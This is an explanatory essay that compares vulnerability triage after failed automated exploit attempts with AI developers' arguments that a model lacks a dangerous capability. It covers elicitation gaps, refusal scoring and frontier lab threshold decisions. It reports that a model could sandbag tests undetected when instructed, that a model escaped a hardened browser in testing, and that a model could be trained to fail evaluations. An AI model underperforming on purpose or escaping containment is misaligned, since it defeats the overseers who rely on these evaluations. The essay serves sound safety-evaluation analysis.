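Some large software projects fix memory errors without requiring an exploit. Mozilla often lists a batch of such errors in its Firefox advisories and presumes that, with enough effort, someone could have exploited some of them. Under its severity guidelines for Chrome, Google rates a memory error largely by where it occurs, so one in the main browser process ranks above one inside a sandbox. The Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers very liberally because, according to the kernel's documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and this is often not evident when developers fix it.

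A failed attempt has almost no role in these policies. They suit projects that write their own fixes and protect huge numbers of users with each one. But everyone who installs the software still has to decide which bugs to prioritize, since a company that runs Linux can't treat every kernel bug as an emergency.

US government agencies have a decision tree for prioritizing vulnerabilities, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). A few questions about a flaw lead to one of four decisions, which CISA (2022) calls Track, Track\*, Attend and Act in its guide to the tree. Track and Track\* allow repair on the normal schedule, Attend calls for an earlier repair, and Act calls for repair as soon as possible.

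The question about exploitation has three answers: "none", "public PoC" (a published demonstration, or a well-known way to exploit the flaw) and "active". CISA states that the answer describes the present and does not measure how feasible an exploit would be. A team's own failed attempt therefore does not count toward the answer, and neither does a successful one if the team keeps it private and the method isn't already well known.

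*Gathering Information About Exploitation*, a manual from CERT/CC, which helped develop SSVC, lists kinds of flaw that always have a well-known method of exploitation, such as path traversal and SQL injection. For those, exploitation should be rated at least "public PoC" even if an agent has failed repeatedly. For the rest, "none" means that someone searched the right places for exploits and attacks and found nothing. CERT/CC recommends repeating the search often, perhaps daily if it can be automated.

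A failed attempt could still affect the answer to another question, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack. CISA accepts one effective barrier as grounds for "no", and says that a defence such as ASLR may provide one. If a flaw would give total control of an essential system but isn't known to be exploited, "no" leads to Track\* and "yes" to the higher priority, Attend. But CISA defines "no" to mean that the analyst can't sketch a plausible path with current information, not that automation is impossible. A failure that reveals a specific barrier therefore supports a "no" much better than one that ran out of time.

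CISA made a version of this approach compulsory for civilian federal agencies in June 2026. *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the repair deadline on four facts: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether they would gain partial or total control. According to Tenable, the shortest deadline is three days and the longest is the next system upgrade. A listed flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline even on an internal system, so a failed attempt can't extend the deadline. At one large agency, CISA found that only 1 per cent of cases needed a repair within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade.

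Agencies therefore already have a way to postpone most repairs without attempting an exploit. CISA publishes its own answers to every question except the one about exposure, but Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that those answers covered only 45.8 per cent of CVE entries. For the others, an agency must decide for itself whether attackers could automate the exploit, and it may be tempted to conclude from its own tool's failure that they could not.

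FedRAMP certifies cloud companies that serve the US government. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), mandatory from 7 December 2026, requires these companies to decide whether each flaw is likely to be exploitable. FedRAMP accepts that most flaws reported by scanners are not. But companies must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence proving otherwise, and those that recklessly dismiss flaws risk their certification. A failed run by a tool of unknown sensitivity would hardly count as such proof.

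Under the stricter standard in *Knox's FedRAMP 20x Vulnerability Management Rubric*, the provider Knox Systems calls a flaw "not likely exploitable" only if affirmative technical evidence supports that conclusion. The company classifies a flaw as likely exploitable if a security tool confirms a working attack path, but the absence of a public exploit proves nothing by itself. By the same reasoning, a failed attempt would support a "not likely exploitable" rating only with an explanation of why it failed, such as unreachable code.

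Several companies now sell verdicts of this kind. *Novee launches exploitability validation for security teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service to which customers upload findings from scanners and other sources. Novee's agents try to reproduce each finding in the customer's environment and return a verdict with the evidence and reasoning behind it. Xint presents its automated reproductions as evidence for answering FedRAMP's question about exploitability.

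Testing in the customer's environment avoids some of the problems of an artificial one, and the evidence lets an engineer check the verdict. But Lagonsin's report gives no figure for how often Novee's agents miss exploitable flaws, and without one a customer can't calculate how far a negative verdict should lower the priority. Customers should ask how often the agents miss comparable exploitable flaws, and whether the service distinguishes "we found what blocks the attack" from "our attack did not work". Czarniak warns that when an attack on a flaw in permissions or business logic has no clear result, an agent can't reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attack was badly built.

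A company's scoring formula can also distort the effect of a failed attempt. Czarniak suggests a 0-to-100 score weighted 20 per cent on severity, 40 on the system's exposure and data, and 40 on the threat. The threat score is 75 if a demonstration exists or AI agents could easily exploit that kind of flaw, and 25 if an exploit is theoretical and highly complex. If a team lowers the threat score from 75 to 25 after a failed attempt, the total drops by 20 points on every system, whatever the tool's sensitivity. Even a flaw that engineers have proved unexploitable could score above 50 on an exposed server, because the other parts of the score don't change. A team using such a score should handle failed attempts separately, with the expected-loss comparison.

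### A rule for the repair queue

A team should ignore a failure if the run never tested the finding, for example because the model refused or the application did not start. It should also ignore a failure if attackers are already using the flaw or a public exploit works on the affected version and configuration, because *p* is then close to 1. The same applies if waiting is still expected to do more harm than fixing now, as with the exposed server.

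If the run was valid but nobody has measured the tool's sensitivity on similar flaws, the team should use the failure only to break ties. When two findings have the same exposure, possible damage and repair cost, the team can fix the one the tool failed to exploit after the other. The team doesn't know how strong this evidence is, so it should not outweigh a difference in exposure or damage.

A failure may justify a delay if all of these conditions hold:

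- The tool's sensitivity on comparable flaws exceeds *s*\*, even at the low end of its confidence interval.
- Attackers can't reach the system directly from the internet, or an engineer has confirmed what blocks the attack.
- A recent search found no public exploit and no reports of attacks.
- The finding stays open, with a date for its repair.

The expected loss also limits how long the repair can wait. For the isolated server, the expected loss after the failed attempt is about $7,100 for every three months of waiting, and fixing now costs an extra $10,000. If the chance of attack stays the same, waiting is worthwhile for a little over four months. If the next planned stop is six months away, the team should pay for the earlier repair or find a cheap way to make an attack harder in the meantime.

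A team should revise its deadlines when the facts change, which can mean ending a delay early. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that the federal deadlines also change with the facts.

| What has changed | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an exploit or reports attacks | Bring the repair forward without waiting for a retest |
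| The system becomes reachable, or someone turns off a mitigation | Recalculate the expected loss and retest in the new configuration |
| Another finding supplies something the failed attempt lacked | Test the two flaws together |
| The maker releases a patch that reveals the flaw | Raise the estimated chance of attack and reconsider the delay |
| A new model or harness exploits known flaws that the old one missed | Retest the postponed findings, starting with the largest expected losses |

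Retests can be cheap. FORGE cost an average of $1.50 per vulnerability, so a similar run on 1,000 postponed findings would cost about $1,500. Serious attempts at full exploits can cost far more. If the new model is publicly available, the team should raise its estimate of *a* before the retests finish, because attackers can use the model too.

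## How does this compare with showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

An AI developer whose model fails tests for a dangerous capability may want to conclude that the model lacks it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument: the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A model has a capability if at least one way of using the model succeeds, just as a flaw is exploitable if at least one program exploits it. Two hundred failed prompts therefore don't rule out the possibility that another prompt would work.

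A single failed run can be evidence both that a flaw is unexploitable and that the model lacks the skill to exploit it, but it is weaker evidence for each if neither answer is known. Suppose the flaw has a 50 per cent chance of being exploitable, the model has an independent 50 per cent chance of having the skill, and the run succeeds if and only if both are true. A failure leaves three equally likely combinations, so each probability falls to 33 per cent. The failure would prove that the flaw was unexploitable if the team already knew that the model had the skill, or that the model lacked the skill if a developer already knew that the flaw was exploitable. Nobody knows how many flaws in ExploitGym are exploitable, so a low score there is hard to interpret as a sign of inability.

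### The inability argument step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that an AI model lacks dangerous cyberattack capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into parts specific enough to test.

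The developer first lists scenarios in which the model could help cause serious harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest scenarios, assuming that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

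Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a secret string hidden in a prepared system. The model gives too much help if a non-expert using it does as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next class of attacker. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how both groups perform with only an internet search.

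The developer then decides how to use the model in the test. People might consult it in a chat, or it might work as an agent, with or without human hints. An attacker with some technical skill could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model, so testing only one setup may not be enough. Finally, the developer runs the tests and has to show that the results are correct and that the model performed as well as it could.

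An error at any step of the test can cause a false negative, in which a model fails despite having the capability. Each of these errors has a counterpart in automated exploitation.

| What the developer must show | How a failed test can mislead | Similar error when testing a finding |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios include the easiest route to serious harm | Attackers use a route that nobody listed | The success check detects only code execution, but an attacker steals data |
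| The tasks stand in for real attacks | The tasks require other skills, or the pass mark is too high | The test machine lacks software that production has |
| The setup matches how attackers would use the model | The model fails alone but succeeds with human help | The agent tests one flaw, but an attacker combines two |
| The model performed at full strength | It refused, gave up or had a poor harness | The exploiter refused, gave up or ran out of time |
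| The results are correct | A faulty grader rejected a success | A broken harness made every run fail |

The assumption about easy scenarios is weaker than it looks because predicted difficulty can be a poor guide to what a model will solve, as in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests. A developer who tests only the attacks it expects to be easy could miss others that the model can carry out.

Goemans and colleagues list further objections to their own template. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer can't include them. Commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Outside experts can check the choice of tasks, and national security agencies can advise on the scenarios.

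The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. If each of the five claims in the table has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent is the probability that at least one claim is false, in which case the model's failures in testing may be weak evidence that it lacks the capability. This is not the probability that the model is dangerous, since a badly tested model may still lack the capability.

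### Closing the elicitation gap

Eliciting a capability means getting a model to show it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieved in a test and what it could achieve with better prompting, tools, time or access. The gap can be large. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an experimental harness, its score on one automated test more than doubled. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method affected results on some agentic tasks much more than the model version did. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes elicited hidden capabilities from models long after release.

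Testers can also be wrong about which model they tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Anthropic's filters screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who did not search the logs could have mistaken Opus 4.8's failures for Fable 5's. Some early evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview used an internal version that, according to Epoch AI, was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so a conclusion drawn from the early version would not have applied to it.

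Guidelines by METR (2024) set out a procedure for narrowing the gap. Evaluators should give the model the best available harness and at least some fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that it follows instructions and uses its tools properly. They should then run it on practice tasks, study its failures and improve the setup before running the actual test. This active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass the evaluation by training a model to fail its particular tasks.

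METR's guidelines treat failures differently depending on their cause. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and is easy to fix, such as when the harness cuts off the instructions, the model refuses, or it gives up with most of its budget left. Evaluators should correct the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to overcome such failures on the practice tasks but may leave them uncorrected in the final test. Some fixes help on one task but hurt on others. Checking every step, for example, reduces mistakes but may use up the model's budget. METR lets evaluators either correct these cases or work on the most important ones in practice.

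Counting a refusal as a success deliberately overstates what the model can do. In ExploitGym, this rule would raise GPT-5.4's score from 6 to 10 per cent. The rule makes sense for a developer who wants an upper limit on the model's ability, but a security team should discard refused runs, because a refusal doesn't show that the flaw is exploitable.

How evaluators score refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The threshold was 80 per cent, the score of a panel of experts. Astra scored 63.3 per cent if refusals counted as wrong and 90 per cent if they counted as right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores, which would give about 86 per cent on OpenAI's test.

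Evaluators can't try every improvement, so they also need to leave a safety margin and act before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. If a score of 60 would be dangerous and better elicitation might double the model's score, the developer has to act at 30. That margin would have been slightly too small for the test on which the experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's score. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds partly because some attackers have resources that evaluators lack. A government, for instance, may have a private collection of vulnerabilities on which to fine-tune a model.

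How hard evaluators should try to elicit a dangerous capability depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for scenarios with unsophisticated attackers but want the best methods known for more capable ones. Developers don't always match their elicitation to the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework half marks on this point. The framework named suitable methods, including fine-tuning and tools, but did not show that the company's efforts would match those of likely attackers.

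METR presented its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It suggested several ways to check the procedure, such as asking a second team to improve on the results. Evaluators can also try the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques. Because the evaluators know the skill is there, they can measure how often a technique reveals it, just as a security team can measure an exploiter's sensitivity on flaws with known exploits. However, a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to reveal than one nobody has noticed yet.

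In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), its researchers report early results from studying transcripts of agents' test runs. Evaluators can use these transcripts to tell whether a low score came from a lack of skill or from something they could have fixed.

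A model might also underperform deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in tests where OpenAI instructed it to.

### How developers now word their conclusions

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. Developers still have to decide how to treat each new model, and some now take precautions in case it has such a capability.

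OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI did not yet claim that Astra had the capability, but it tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

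An inability argument shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Without good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability, the developer takes precautions before any attack has succeeded. FedRAMP's rule on automated exploits similarly puts the burden of proof on cloud companies.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from the expert-led tests. In one, the model broke out of a hardened browser. In another, it started from an account with few privileges and took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

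In Irregular's tests, Astra had no access to the public internet and broke into no fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 subagents, which can work on parts of a problem at the same time, according to the system card, the report OpenAI published with the model. The difference in setup may explain part of the difference in results.

In biology, OpenAI still argues from a model's inability to do something dangerous. It tested Astra against a Critical threshold that covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Astra scored below the preliminary pass mark on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The closest result was 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell would package. But OpenAI also describes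 its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score below the mark does not show that the model's true ability is below it. OpenAI would also need evidence that better elicitation could not raise the scores to the pass marks, which on the closest test would take an improvement of about 14 per cent.

Anthropic ran into a different problem in February 2026, when its tests became too easy. One threshold in its safety policy is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would simply have ruled this out if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below certain levels, but according to the system card, the model had roughly reached them. Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

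The company nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future harnesses, but some thought a sufficiently powerful harness would already bring it close to the threshold. Their answers therefore depended on the same elicitation gap that makes test scores hard to interpret.

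Anthropic based an argument in a risk report on this evidence, which METR (2026) reviewed and found inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all clearly answered "no", about one in six of all employees could still disagree. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and there were no public reports that it had done so. The lack of reports is evidence only to the extent that someone would probably have noticed such automation and made it public.

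The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because models already scored so highly. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had also become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Meanwhile, Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It accepted that its models might already give significant help. A model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one without any change in its abilities, just as a flaw that only crashes a server can be exploitable under one definition and not another.

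In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 used different wording for different risks. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. It called a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the scores were close to the maximum. It concluded that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, for reasons including weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch.

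Specific weaknesses like these are better evidence than a low score, just as a known obstacle to an exploit is better evidence than a failed run. But they can still result from how the evaluators tested the model. The people who looked for dangerous uses generally worked with an earlier version whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. That version sometimes refused or underperformed anyway, and Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in it. The testers also disagreed, with two chemistry experts rating the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it zero for usefulness.

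### Where bugs and models differ

A negative result becomes weaker evidence over time in both cases, because attackers improve and people learn to get more out of a released model, while the flaw in a given version of a program and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same. But a security team can often fix a flaw for less than it would cost to find out whether anyone could exploit it.

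A team that has fixed a software flaw no longer needs to know whether it was exploitable, but an AI developer has no equally simple remedy for a dangerous capability. Refusals and filters work more like mitigations, since they make a skill harder to use without removing it. Removing the skill would also take it away from defenders, who use exploit development to test their own systems. The developer therefore has to find out what the model can do without its safeguards and then decide how much protection it needs.

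The developer does have an advantage before release, because outsiders can't use the model yet. It can retest with a better harness, add safeguards or delay the launch. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, some of these options remain open after release. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching for new kinds of attack after release, revising the safety case when they appear and having a procedure for taking the model offline. They also point out that harm may spread faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

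Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and build a better harness. A software maker can't recall old copies either, but most owners of a vulnerable server want the patch, while someone using a model for attacks has no reason to install a safer version. METR's guidelines also consider theft, since an attacker who steals a model can do the same things with it.

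*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared the dangerous capabilities of two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with and without safeguards. The gap between the protected and unprotected versions grew with the size of the model. The paper estimated dangerous capability indirectly, by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, which may overstate the danger if the model knows less about dangerous subjects. The result still suggests that a developer who tests a large open model only with its safeguards on could greatly underestimate what others will be able to do with it. A safety margin for public weights also has to allow for years of improvements by other people.

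One working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable on the tested system, but breaking into one browser would not show that a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI combined the browser test result with the operating system test and several benchmarks. Results from many tasks can also support a conclusion about a model when each result alone is weak evidence. A team deciding about a single finding can't average its failures on that finding with failures on others in the same way.

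Errors in the two kinds of testing can add up. If a developer underestimates what a model can do and releases it, attackers may be able to use it to exploit flaws that security teams put off fixing because their own tools failed to exploit them. Security teams should therefore not estimate the chance of attack from the developer's test scores alone, especially when the model's weights are public and attackers can improve it without anyone else knowing.
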